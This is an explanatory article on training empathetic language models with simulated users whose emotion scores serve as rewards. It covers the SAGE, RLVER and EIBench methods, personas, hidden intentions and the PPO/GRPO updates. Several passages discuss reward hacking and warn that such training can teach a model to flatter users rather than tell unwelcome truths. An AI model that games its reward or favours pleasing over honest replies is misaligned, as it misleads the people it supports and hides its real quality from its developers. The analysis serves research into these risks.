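# Simulated users with emotion scores as rewards for training empathetic language models

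## Why researchers gave simulated users a mood to report

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in a chat with a second language model. Researchers give it a persona, a problem and a wish. In 2025 a group at Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had the simulated user also update an emotion score after every message it receives. The score runs from 0 to 100 and represents how good the person feels. The group first used the final score of each conversation to rank chat models on emotional support, and then used it to train one.

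Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming, needs a grade for every attempt, and a consoling message is much harder to grade than the answer to a math problem. Simulated users help address this difficulty by reporting emotion scores, which serve as grades for the supporting model, the one that does the consoling.

### Attempt, reward, update

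In reinforcement learning, a language model repeatedly writes answers to prompts. A program or another model scores each answer, and this score is the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. This requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, but no example answers for the model to copy.

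A raw reward means little, since 0.6 may be an excellent result on a hard prompt and a poor one on an easy prompt. The two algorithms relevant here correct for this in different ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, and bases the update on the gap between the actual reward and the estimate. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the critic is often as large as the model itself, so it adds considerably to the memory and computation needed. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It has the model answer the same prompt several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the standard form described in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), divides by the group's standard deviation.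 Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have an average of 0.5 and come out at about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so training pushes the model towards the last two and away from the first two. Both algorithms also limit how far a single update can move the model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO on its model V3, which also plays the simulated user by default in the Tencent experiments.

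For chat, developers have often taken the reward from a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to predict which answers they would like. The model in training can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, explains that the developers had seen this in large training runs, so they used rules instead for reasoning tasks. For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a program checks whether it is correct. For a programming task, a compiler runs the code against prepared test cases.

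This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A fixed function checks the answer and gives a set reward if it is correct and none otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) extends the list of suitable tasks to formal proofs, factual questions with an entry in a database, and games that end in a win or a loss. It also notes that a program can still pass weak tests without being correct.

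### A reply with no answer key

Suppose someone writes that her manager criticised her in front of the whole team. She might want a list of steps for raising the matter with the manager, or she might find such a list unwelcome, and her message could be the same either way. The Tencent group's test characters include some who only want a listener while they vent and others who want help thinking through a moral dilemma without being judged. A reply that suits one of them can fail with another, so there is no stored answer to compare it with. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts emotional conversation with mathematics and code, because in emotional conversation there is often no single correct response and what matters is how the other person's state shifts over several turns.

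When a task has no answer key, researchers can give a language model a conversation and some criteria and ask it for a grade. This is cheap and works for almost any task that can be described in words. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) centres its case on a drawback of this method for emotional support, which is that these judges often use a fixed prompt and don't track how the user's mood changes during the conversation. A transcript full of kind phrases can then earn a good grade even if a real person would have felt brushed off by the third message.

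### What researchers tried first

Imitation is the oldest data-driven approach. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built ESConv, the dataset that most later work uses. They gave 5,449 applicants a tutorial on support skills and paired the 425 who passed with other crowdworkers who brought a problem. The problem was current in about three quarters of the conversations. A model trained on ESConv learns to predict what the human supporter wrote next. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of emotional-support systems, found 330 citations of the dataset by June 2025.

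ESConv already included mood reports from human help-seekers, who rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5 before and after each conversation. Liu and colleagues counted support as effective if the rating went down; in the example they print, it fell from 5 to 2. But those ratings cover only finished conversations. During reinforcement learning, a model keeps writing new replies, and there is no help-seeker to report how each reply made them feel.

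So researchers trained networks to do the rating. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) split expressed empathy into three parts: showing warmth, communicating an understanding of the person's feelings, and asking about what the person has left unsaid. In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021), Sharma, Lin and colleagues trained a model to rewrite replies, using the rise in a classifier's score as a reward. The classifier was built on the 2020 framework and scores a reply from 0 to 6 with an accuracy of about 80%. A model could score well by turning every reply into "I understand how you feel", so they added rewards for fluency, coherence and text that fits the particular post. But the classifier still rates the wording of a reply and doesn't measure how a reader reacts to it.

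*HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had already used the predicted sentiment of the user's next message as a reward. In one example, a user describes freezing with fear when their turn came on a roller coaster. A model rewarded for the cheerfulness of its own reply answered that it sounded like a lot of fun, while the model rewarded for the user's predicted sentiment guessed that the user had been scared. Crowdworkers rated the second model's empathy at 3.33 out of 5, against 3.18 for the first and 3.01 for a model trained only by imitation. These differences are modest and come from 50 dialogues, and the sentiment predictor was right only about 71% of the time. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018) had earlier used the user's sentiment as an immediate reward in a bus-information service, and tested the idea on a simulated user whose sentiment was sampled from an existing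 dialogue dataset.

Simulated help-seekers became much richer once language models could play both sides of a conversation. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had one copy of ChatGPT play the patient and another play the therapist. After each exchange, a third copy read the dialogue and answered a multiple-choice question on whether the patient's emotional problem was solved. The researchers sampled this answer ten times, turned the answers into numbers and averaged them. If the average reached a threshold, the dialogue ended and the average became the reward; otherwise, the turn received a small penalty. They used these rewards to train a small add-on model that picks the therapist's next move from ESConv's eight strategies, such as asking a question or offering reassurance.

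Trained by imitation alone, this planner solved 73% of the 130 test cases, fewer than the 77% that ChatGPT solved without a planner. Reinforcement learning raised the planner's figure to 85%. This is decent evidence against relying on imitation, though the same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the test result. Human annotators preferred the trained planner overall to each of three rival methods, but on comforting it lost to one of them, a prompting method called Ask-an-Expert, winning 14% of comparisons and losing 27%.

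*Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) still uses a variant of this arrangement, with GPT-5 as both help-seeker and judge, but only for evaluation. Its training reward is based on matching the strategies that human supporters chose in ESConv. When GPT-5 played the supporter, it solved none of the test cases within ten turns, while the best of the paper's own, much smaller models solved 40%. In the 2023 experiment, the far weaker ChatGPT had solved 77% within eight turns. A stricter judge or a prompt format that did not suit GPT-5 is a more plausible explanation than GPT-5 being so much worse at this task than its predecessor. Either way, success rates from different judges are not comparable.

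### Making the mood the reward

In the Tencent group's method, the simulated user reports its current mood as a score out of 100, and the supporting model's reward is that score divided by 100, so a score of 70 gives a reward of 0.70.

The Tencent design differs from the 2023 arrangement mostly in who does the grading. Deng and colleagues had one model play the patient and a separate one assess the result, whereas in the Tencent design the model that plays the person also does the grading. This model has the person's history and hidden intention, which is what the person wants from the conversation but does not say. It reasons about how the latest message would make the person feel, changes the emotion score accordingly and then writes the person's next message in the new mood. The supporting model sees only the messages, so it has to infer the hidden intention from hints. Zhang and colleagues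 write that the most authentic feedback on a chat system would be the feelings of its real users after talking with it, and they offer the simulated user as a stand-in.

Three pieces of work carry the idea forward, and most of the evidence on it concerns them:

- SAGE (May 2025), short for Sentient Agent as a Judge, is the evaluation framework of Zhang and colleagues. It scores models on 100 supportive conversations, the Sentient Benchmark, and its first public ranking covered 18 models.
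- RLVER (July 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Emotion Rewards, makes the SAGE score a training signal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, argue that imitation suffers from scarce data and rigid dialogues, whereas reinforcement learning can aim directly at the user's satisfaction over a whole conversation. They train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with both PPO and GRPO. They also call the reward "verifiable", a word that until then had mostly meant checks like the ones for mathematics and code, and whether it fits is in dispute. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) published the final version of *RLVER* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences.
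- EIBench (June 2026) comes from a different group, at Nanjing University and Alibaba. Its simulated user keeps two numbers, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the supporting model. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also use the changes after each reply in training, because a single score at the end gives no clue as to which reply helped and which did harm.

Whether this training produces better support depends first on what the emotion score measures. It might measure how much better off the simulated user is, or equally whether the model guessed the user's hidden wish. For example, a simulated user written to want praise may score flattery higher than honesty, even when honesty would help more. The score could therefore rise during training without the model giving better support.

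Real people might not react as simulated users do. The help-seekers in ESConv rated their own feelings, whereas in SAGE and RLVER a language model estimates a simulated person's feelings. Those estimates could be consistent from one run to the next and still be wrong about people. Zhu, Dou and colleagues concede that their own simulated help-seekers may miss nuances of real emotional interaction. When the scores are used to rank models, such an error puts some models in the wrong place. It does more damage in training, because the supporting model learns whatever the simulated user rewards, even if no real person would react that way.

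## How the simulated user is built and how it updates its mood

The simulated user's prompts, which Zhang and colleagues print in an appendix, mostly determine what it rewards. Before a conversation starts, a language model uses two of these prompts to invent a person and write the story of that person's problem. Each time the supporting model sends a message, the simulator model is called twice, with one prompt for updating the emotion score and another for writing the person's next message. Wang and colleagues reprint the same prompts for RLVER, so the simulated user works the same way whether it is used to rank models or to train one.

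In SAGE, a simulated user S consists of a persona p, a background story b, a conversation goal g, a hidden intention h and the simulator model M that plays the user. It also has a starting emotion score, e₀.

### Inventing a person

Each persona starts from three trait keywords, three sentences that the person might say when chatting with friends, and an age, all chosen at random. The language model fills in the rest, including name, gender, occupation, habits, hobbies and way of speaking. (The printed prompt, however, contains only the traits and sentences, and leaves the age to the model.) For emotional support conversations, Zhang and colleagues added traits to the pool that tend to come out in them, such as anger, suspicion and anxiety.

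The prompt includes a finished example. Its seeds are small talk about exercise, including a question about which gym equipment trains the leg muscles, and the traits extroverted, casual and impatient. The result is Li Jiajun, a 28-year-old vocal teacher. He reads popular online novels because he has no patience for the classics, and he sometimes stays up too late reading. In conversation he steers the topic with questions, laughs off sarcasm and gets angry at anything that delays solving a problem.

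Details like these can affect the score because the simulator model must consider the person's traits when it judges each message. Three sentences of sympathy before any practical suggestion might annoy Li Jiajun but please someone more patient.

Wang and colleagues argue that giving the simulated users a wide range of behaviour and wishes also reduces reward hacking during training, since a model can't succeed by catering to a single set of preferences. This is plausible, but a language model writes all of the personas, so they may be more alike than the random seeds suggest.

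### Writing the story and the reaction rules

For the background story, the model receives the persona, a theme and a hidden intention. One of the sample themes is how to break up with a lover. The prompts borrow their vocabulary from video games: the simulated user is the "player" and the supporting model is the "NPC", short for non-player character. The model has to write a story in which the player confides in the NPC, and the story has to cover:

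- the cause of the trouble and a timeline of what happened, with the person's thoughts and feelings at each point
- the main conflict, the people in it and its deeper causes
- solutions that the person has already tried without success, and the problems that remain
- how things stand now.

The failed solutions in the story make generic advice less likely to work. For example, if the story includes a failed attempt to talk things over, a supporting model that recommends doing so offers nothing new.

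The model must not write any of the dialogue in advance, but it does write how the person will react. The story describes how the person talks in a good mood (calm and relaxed, for example), in an ordinary one (impatient or at a loss) and in a bad one (agitated, irritable or despairing). The model also writes rules describing what kind of reply would fit the hidden intention and raise the person's mood, and what kind would miss it and lower the mood. The simulator model later receives these rules whenever it updates the score.

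### The eight hidden intentions

The 100 scenarios of the Sentient Benchmark use eight hidden intentions, with between 11 and 15 scenarios for each. The person wants the supporting model to do one of the following:

- analyse the problems in the situation from more than one side
- give advice that can really help with the current difficulties
- help work out why other people in the situation acted as they did
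- guide them in reflecting on what happened and growing from it
- sincerely praise specific things that they did
- listen attentively while they pour out their feelings
- empathise deeply with their feelings, rather than simply offer comfort
- agree that they bear no responsibility and are not at fault.

Zhang and colleagues say the set covers both rational and emotional intentions. They don't label each one, but the first four here look like the rational ones.

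The same reply can raise or lower the emotion score depending on the user's hidden intention. For the woman whose manager criticised her in front of the whole team, a plan for confronting the manager might raise the score if she wants advice but lower it if she wants someone to listen.

The story prompt requires the model to make the person pursue the hidden intention first "rather than seeking specific advice". This suits someone who wants praise or a listener, but it conflicts with the hidden intention of 15 of the 100 people, who want advice. Some of these 15 may therefore be less receptive to practical suggestions than their hidden intention would imply.

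All the simulated users have the same conversation goal, a heart-to-heart talk that satisfies their emotional needs. They must start from the topics in their story and bring up specific events instead of always describing feelings abstractly. They may hint at what they need, but they must not reveal their hidden intention. Wang and colleagues later built a stricter version that reveals even less.

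The supporting model is given none of this information. In SAGE, its entire prompt is one sentence telling it to be an emotionally intelligent conversational partner who makes users feel comfortable or happy, or gives them the help they need. Zhang and colleagues kept the prompt short so that their wording would not influence how the models approach the conversation. The simulated user's goal text is easy to replace, and Wang and colleagues also have a small-talk setting, where the user's hidden intentions include chatting about an interest and waiting for the supporting model to carry the conversation.

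### The emotion call

When a message arrives from the supporting model, the emotion call comes first. In slightly simplified notation:

(eₜ, hₜ) = f_emo(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

Here cₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, ending with the message that has just arrived. The score before this message is eₜ₋₁ and the score after it is eₜ, while hₜ stands for the person's inner thoughts about the message. The function f_emo is a prompt that gives the simulator model the role of an emotion analyst and a fixed series of questions to answer:

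1. What does the supporting model want to express? It might be offering reassurance, for instance, or making a suggestion.
2. Does the message fit the person's goal and hidden intention? If so, which parts does it fit, and if not, why not?
3. What goes through the person's mind, given their persona, their reaction rules and their current score?
4. How does the person feel about the message?
5. By how much does the score change, between −10 and +10?

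The number comes last because a language model produces text in order, and each part influences what follows. Before the simulator model writes the number, it has already written whether the message fits the hidden intention and how the person feels about it. A researcher can also read these answers to see what reasons the model gave when, for example, a score fell after the fourth message. Zhang and colleagues present these inner thoughts as a justification for the score. They are useful for that, although a model's written reasons don't always reflect what produced its answer.

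The formula has the call return the new score directly, whereas in the prompts the simulator model gives only the change, and the framework adds it to the old score:

eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + Δₜ, with Δₜ between −10 and +10

The limits of ±10 appear in the description of the outputs. The printed prompt itself asks only for a positive or negative value.

The final score is the starting score plus the sum of all the changes, so a message that lowers the score by ten points has the same direct effect at the beginning of a conversation as at the end. An early mistake can still lower the final score more overall, because the simulator model uses the current score to help rate later messages, and a user already in a bad mood may be harder to please.

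### The reply call and the five mood bands

Once the score is up to date, the simulator model writes the person's next message:

(aₜ, kₜ) = f_reply(S, cₜ₋₁, eₜ, hₜ)

The message is aₜ, and kₜ is the reasoning behind it, which the supporting model never sees. For this call, the simulator model has the role of an actor. It receives the persona, the story, the conversation and its own answers to the first four questions of the emotion call. In place of the exact score, it gets one of five mood bands:

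| Band | Score | What it stands for | Effect on the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 100 or more | The mood has reached its highest level | The person can thank the supporting model and say goodbye |
| A | 70 to below 100 | A fairly positive experience of the conversation | It continues |
| B | 40 to below 70 | No positive or negative feelings | It continues |
| C | 10 to below 40 | A fairly negative experience of the conversation | It continues |
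| F | Below 10 | The mood has reached its lowest level and the person does not want to go on | The person should say goodbye and leave |

The simulator model ends a conversation by writing "goodbye" or "bye-bye". Zhang and colleagues count conversations that end at the top of the emotion scale as successes and those that end at the bottom as failures, and report both counts alongside each model's average score.

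Before writing each message, the simulator model chooses an attitude (positive, neutral or negative), an aim, a tone that suits the persona and the mood, and finally the content. It has to keep the message short and not bring up too many events at once. If the persona is passive, the simulated user shouldn't ask questions unprompted.

The prompt also separates the mood from the person's feelings about the latest message, and the simulator model has to combine the two. A person in band C can still sound guarded after one thoughtful message. This seems realistic, but it makes the supporting model's job harder, since a guarded reply could mean that either its last message or an earlier one was bad.

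The bands also add some coarseness. Scores of 45 and 65 fall in the same band, so any difference in the person's next message has to come from the inner thoughts. But a one-point drop from 40 to 39 moves the person from neutral to negative.

### One opening message and four replies

Zhang and colleagues show how four chat models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek replied to the same simulated user. The user has been going to a lot of events lately but always feels that something is missing, and asks whether the model has ever felt that way. The user's emotion score at this point is 40.

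| Model | Its reply | Length in tokens | Change | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-Latest (OpenAI) | Suggests that the person may be longing for a deeper connection, real happiness or meaning, and asks which piece is missing | 71 | +10 | 50 |
| Gemini2.5-Pro (Google) | Compares the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base, then goes through possible causes | 207 | −10 | 30 |
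| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Recommends watching for the moments that excite the person, and offers to look for them together | 72 | −5 | 35 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Lists four "gaps" that could explain the feeling and five exercises to try | 320 | +5 | 45 |

A single message can therefore separate two models by 20 points, the most that one turn allows. The simulated user stays in band B with GPT-4o-Latest and o3 but drops to band C with the other two models.

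The person's next messages reflect this. After Gemini2.5-Pro's reply, the person says the analogy sounds impressive but they need more than that. They describe showing their collection at events and then coming home to an empty house, and they question whether the model really understands such loneliness. After DeepSeek-R1's reply, they doubt that paying attention to exciting moments will help, because the emptiness gets worse as soon as an event is over. Both complaints also contain clues. A supporting model that notices the empty house can respond to something much more specific than the opening message offered.

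GPT-4o-Latest gets the highest score and the least new information. The person agrees that the emptiness is obvious, repeats that the events are lively but leave them feeling hollow, and asks again whether the other side has felt the same.

The size of the changes is harder to explain. The two short replies received +10 and −5, so length isn't the reason, and the list of exercises from o3 scored higher than the friendlier, more personal suggestion from DeepSeek-R1, so warmth isn't either. The printed example leaves out the hidden intention, the reaction rules and the inner thoughts, which a reader would need to check whether the +5 and −5 should have been swapped. It shows how the mechanism works, but it's not much evidence that the scores are sensible.

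### How quickly the score can move

From the starting score of 40 in this example, a supporting model needs at least six replies to reach 100, because each reply can add at most ten points. Three replies at −10 bring the score to exactly 10, which is still in band C, and a fourth ends the conversation.

Wang and colleagues limit the number of replies in RLVER, giving eight turns in their list of training settings and a maximum of ten in their description of the experiment. To raise the emotion score from 40 to 100, the supporting model would have to gain an average of 7.5 points per reply over eight turns, or 6 points over ten. Under the eight-turn limit, it can still reach 100 with one reply at −10, but only if the other seven all score +10. With two replies at −10, the highest possible score is 80.

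A perfect score therefore requires a supporting model to please the simulated user almost every time, from early on. One excellent message at the end can't make up for a poor conversation. The simulated user can leave once its score reaches 100, which protects the score from later mistakes. It should also leave if the score drops below 10, and the model then has no chance to recover.

### A partial answer key

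Emotional support has no stored correct answer, but the reaction rules play a somewhat similar role. They are part of the story before the conversation begins, and they describe which replies should raise the score and which should lower it. The emotion call refers the simulator model to these rules several times. The supporting model can't see them, much as a model solving a math problem can't see the answer.

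This improves on asking a judge model whether a conversation was empathetic, because the judge has to infer what the person needed and might reach a different answer the next time. In SAGE, the story specifies much of this in advance, so whether a given reply helps or hurts should at least tend to be consistent across repeated runs of a scenario. The rules also allow the same reply to raise one simulated user's score and lower another's, which isn't possible with a general criterion such as warmth.

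But the simulator model still has a lot of discretion. The rules describe kinds of replies, and the model has to classify each message. If a rule has shallow comfort lower the mood, for instance, the model has to determine whether "that sounds exhausting" is shallow. The story prompt also doesn't require the size of the mood changes to be specified. A reply that clearly fits the hidden intention could receive +3 or +9, a difference of 48 points over eight replies. In contrast, the answer key to a mathematics problem determines the whole reward.

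A bigger weakness is that a language model derives the rules from the persona, the theme and the hidden intention, without consulting anyone who has had the problem. If it misjudges what such a person would welcome, the scores will reflect that mistake, even if the simulator model follows the rules faithfully. And when the simulated user wants to hear that they are not at fault, the rules themselves reward agreement.

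### What the number stands for

The emotion call defines the emotion score as "whether the character enjoys and is engaged in the current dialogue". The score covers the character's experience of the conversation, not how distressed they are or whether they feel relief from the problem that brought them there.

The bands support the reading that the score measures how the person feels about the conversation. Band A stands for a positive experience of the conversation, and band F for not wanting to continue it. In the example, the person starts at 40, which is in band B and means that they have no positive or negative feelings, but their opening message describes a persistent sense that something is missing from their life. These are consistent only if the band refers to the conversation, which has barely begun.

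After reading o3's reply, the simulated user talks about a blind date who hardly reacted to anything they said, and about how much the rejection hurt. This message contains more pain than the opening one, but the emotion score has gone up from 40 to 45. That would be odd if the score measured distress, but it makes sense as a measure of engagement, because people tend to open up when a conversation is going reasonably well.

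The help-seekers in ESConv instead rated the intensity of the emotion they came with. A conversation could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other. If someone's mother is seriously ill, a good listener might bring enjoyment and engagement close to 100 while the person remains as sad as before, and it would be unfair to call that a failure. The opposite case is more worrying. Someone who has slept badly for months might find it tiresome to hear that they should see a doctor, and the supporting model would lose points for what may be its most useful advice. The simulation ends with the conversation, so the score can't rise later if the advice turns out to be good.

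However, the definition is partly unclear. In the prompts, the person's emotion in the conversation consists of participation "and emotion", which is circular, and the story prompt mentions despair as one way of talking in a low mood. Because of this wording, the simulator model may well let some of the person's distress affect the score. The score therefore mainly reflects how much the person likes the conversation, but also an unknown amount of general unhappiness.

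Whether this is a good thing to measure depends on the setting. Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios around the support people get from peers, friends and family, including advice and comfort, and explicitly excluded professional counselling. Wang and colleagues repeat this restriction for RLVER. Enjoyment and engagement are a fairly reasonable standard for a chat with a friend, because most people would stop confiding in a friend whose replies they disliked. But a counselling session can be uncomfortable and still do some good, and none of the eight hidden intentions involves diagnosis or treatment, so a high score is not evidence that a model could do a therapist's work.

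## How RLVER turns the mood score into a training signal

RLVER trains a supporting model on its own conversations with simulated users. The simulator model stays the same throughout.

Wang and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters, as the supporting model. It had already been trained to follow instructions in general but had no special training in emotional support, so they attribute any improvement to the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 plays the simulated users.

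### One training step

The 500 training scenarios cover the same eight hidden intentions as the Sentient Benchmark, with 57 to 66 scenarios for each. They are separate from the benchmark's 100 scenarios. A training step works like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of scenarios, and in each one the simulated user sends an opening message.
2. The supporting model replies.
3. The simulator model updates the emotion score and writes the user's next message.
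4. The conversation continues until it reaches the turn limit or the score hits a bound, meaning that the user is either satisfied or fed up.
5. The program divides the final score by 100 to get the reward.
6. PPO or GRPO uses the rewards to update the supporting model.

The reward formula is short:

r = e_T / 100, where e_T = S_emotion(h_T)

Here h_T is the whole conversation, with T replies from the supporting model, and e_T is the emotion score at the end. The formula has no bonus for reaching 100 in fewer replies.

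The update itself follows the usual pattern for reinforcement learning:

θ_new = θ_old + α∇J(θ_old)

The model's parameters are θ, and J is the reward it can expect with them. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which small changes to the parameters would raise that reward fastest, and the learning rate α scales the size of the change. Wang and colleagues list these settings:

| Setting | Value |
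| --- | --- |
| Batch size | 32 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, with a warm-up of 50 steps |
| Conversations per scenario | 1 for PPO, 4 for GRPO |
| Sampling temperature of the supporting model | 1 |
| Turns per conversation | 8 |

A temperature of 1 means the supporting model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities. It therefore produces different replies to the same message, and the algorithm needs this variety to learn which replies do better.

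If the batch size counts scenarios, each training step takes 32 conversations with PPO and 128 with GRPO. Each reply requires two calls to the simulator model, so eight-turn conversations require up to 512 calls per step for PPO and 2,048 for GRPO. This takes much more computation than comparing a number with an answer key.

The supporting model also meets the same simulated users many times. Wang and colleagues describe its style as late as training step 350, by which point it would have gone through the 500 training scenarios about 22 times. The separate test scenarios should show whether it has only learned to handle these particular users, but not whether it has learned to suit DeepSeek-V3, which plays the users in the test as well.

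### Four conversations about the same problem

With GRPO, the supporting model has four separate conversations with the same simulated user. Suppose they end with emotion scores of 20, 50, 70 and 100, which give rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The average reward is 0.6, and the standard deviation is √((0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16) / 4), or about 0.29. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the conversation's advantage, which determines whether the update makes the model's replies in that conversation more or less likely, and how strongly.

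| Final score | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.37 |
| 50 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| 70 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| 100 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.37 |

Some software divides by three instead of four when calculating the standard deviation, which makes the advantages about ±1.19 and ±0.30 but leaves their signs and order the same.

A score of 50 gives the replies a negative advantage here, but it would give them a large positive one if the other three conversations had ended at 10. Dividing the scores by 100 does not affect GRPO, because scores of 20, 50, 70 and 100 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.

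GRPO has the drawback of treating small score differences like large ones. Four conversations that end at 2, 4, 6 and 8 get the same advantages as four that end at 20, 40, 60 and 80, although the first four were all failures. This probably matters most early in training. About three quarters of the untrained model's conversations on the benchmark end below 10. If the training scenarios are equally hard, all four conversations would end below 10 in at least a third of the groups. In those groups, a few points from the simulator model would determine which replies the update favours.

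The four attempts are also harder to compare than four answers to a math problem, because the simulated user responds to what the supporting model writes and the conversations diverge after the first reply. The same user may mention the hidden wish almost openly in the third message of one attempt and never get near it in another. Part of the gap between scores of 50 and 70 can therefore come from luck in how DeepSeek-V3 played the user.

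### What PPO does instead

With PPO, each scenario has only one conversation, so the algorithm compares that conversation's reward with the critic's estimate instead of with the rewards of a group.

The critic can make a new estimate as the conversation goes on. Take a conversation with only three replies that ends with a reward of 0.60:

| Reply | Estimate before the reply | Estimate after it, or final reward | Difference |
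| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.25 |

The drop after reply 2 suggests that it did harm, even though the conversation ended well. PPO usually combines the critic with generalised advantage estimation. PSRL's *RLVR*, the documentation of a software library for this kind of training, also describes this pairing. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how much each reply's advantage depends on later differences. If λ is 0, each reply's advantage is just its own difference. If λ is 1 and later rewards count in full, all the differences that follow are added to it. The advantages are then +0.20, +0.10 and +0.25, so the second reply's advantage is positive despite the drop. Actual implementations apply the same principle to each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

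All of this depends on the critic's estimates being good, and the critic has to learn to make them during training from the same final scores. RLVER's list of settings omits λ and any details of the critic, so it is hard to judge how well PPO could distinguish good replies from bad ones within a conversation.

PPO limits each update by comparing a token's probability under the new parameters with its probability under the old ones. If ρ is this ratio and A is the advantage, the objective for the token is

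min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a token that had a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage gains nothing more once its probability passes 0.36. Wang and colleagues expected this to allow safer exploration of different ways to respond to people, and they included GRPO as a more conservative comparison.

Many versions of these algorithms also penalise the trained model for moving too far from the original, measured by the KL divergence between their word probabilities. Wang and colleagues say their GRPO updates don't use this penalty. Instead, they mention two additions to the training objective meant to discourage the supporting model from adapting to quirks of the simulation. Entropy regularisation encourages the model to keep a range of words probable, and a reward-weighted imitation loss makes it imitate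 higher-reward replies more strongly. They don't give the weight of either addition, so it's hard to know how much protection they offered.

### The two prompts

Wang and colleagues train each algorithm with two prompts for the supporting model. Both open by telling the model that it is chatting with a friend and is good at making that friend feel better. One then requires the model to think about the content and style of its reply before writing it. The model must put this thinking between a pair of markers and the reply after them.

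In one published conversation, a simulated user says that their boss dismissed their idea in a meeting. The user's hidden intention is to hear sincere praise and feel that the other person is determined to support them. Late in the conversation, they say they still lack confidence. The trained model writes in its thinking block that the user now needs direct encouragement, then replies that speaking up took courage. The emotion score depends on the reply, and nothing grades the thinking separately. But the model generates both, so an update that makes a successful reply more likely also reinforces the thinking that led to it.

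The other prompt doesn't require thinking. Wang and colleagues use it as a control to measure what explicit thinking contributes, but the two prompts also differ in other ways. The control prompt includes advice, absent from the thinking prompt, to write brief, casual replies with everyday words, flexible grammar and interjections. The thinking prompt includes an instruction to consider emotionally intelligent strategies. Some of any difference between the two trained models may therefore come from these instructions. For example, a model prompted to be brief may well write less about the user's feelings, with or without a thinking block.

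If the supporting model breaks the thinking format, the reward is zero, the same as for leaving the user in the worst possible mood. The format is the only part of the reward that a simple program can check, as it would a boxed answer in mathematics. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether one misplaced marker reduces a whole conversation's reward to zero. If it does, and the conversation that ended at 100 in the GRPO example contains such a mistake, the four rewards become 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0. That conversation's advantage then falls from +1.37 to −1.30, and the update discourages everything in it, including its good replies.

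Both prompts also give the supporting model the goal of improving the friend's mood or bringing the two closer together. The model therefore doesn't have to discover from the rewards that mood matters. Training teaches it which replies raise the simulated user's mood.

The one-sentence prompt in SAGE is a little broader than RLVER's prompts because it also mentions giving users the help they need. A supporting model trained with RLVER could still learn to give practical help, because 58 of the 500 simulated users want advice and their scores should rise when they get it. But neither the goal in the prompt nor the reward gives separate weight to whether a reply is honest or good for the friend in the long run, so both favour the more pleasant reply when the truth is unwelcome.

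The difference in prompts also complicates comparisons with other models. Wang and colleagues gave the leading commercial models the short SAGE prompt. An RLVER model run with its training prompt has more specific instructions about what the simulated user will reward, which may account for some of its score.

### One reward for a whole conversation

A conversation can contain eight or more replies, but it ends with a single reward. In the standard form of GRPO, every reply in the conversation then gets the same advantage. Suppose the conversation that ended at 70 began at 40 and the emotion score changed as follows:

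+10, +10, −10, +5, +5, +5, 0, +5

The third reply clearly went badly, but it gets the same +0.34 as the others, so the update makes that reply more probable. In the conversation that ended at 20, even a reply that raised the score by ten points would get −1.37. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

The errors partly cancel out over many conversations. A type of reply that usually helps will appear more often in conversations that end well, so its advantages will be positive on average. But this takes more conversations than grading each reply separately would, and every conversation requires many calls to a large simulator model. This is somewhat wasteful, because the simulator has already produced a score change for every reply.

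There is still a good argument for using only the final score. Asking "what did your manager say afterwards?" might lower an impatient user's score by two points but bring out the detail that makes the next three replies successful. A reward based only on the immediate change would discourage the question. A reward based on the final score gives the question some credit for the later improvement, but gives equal credit to replies that contributed nothing.

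### Settings that remain unclear

RLVER's description of the reward isn't entirely consistent. When describing the experiment, the paper uses the final score as the reward for the entire dialogue. The method description gives the same formula but adds that, for intermediate optimisation steps, the reward for each turn is the emotion score at that moment. The paper doesn't explain how the two fit together.

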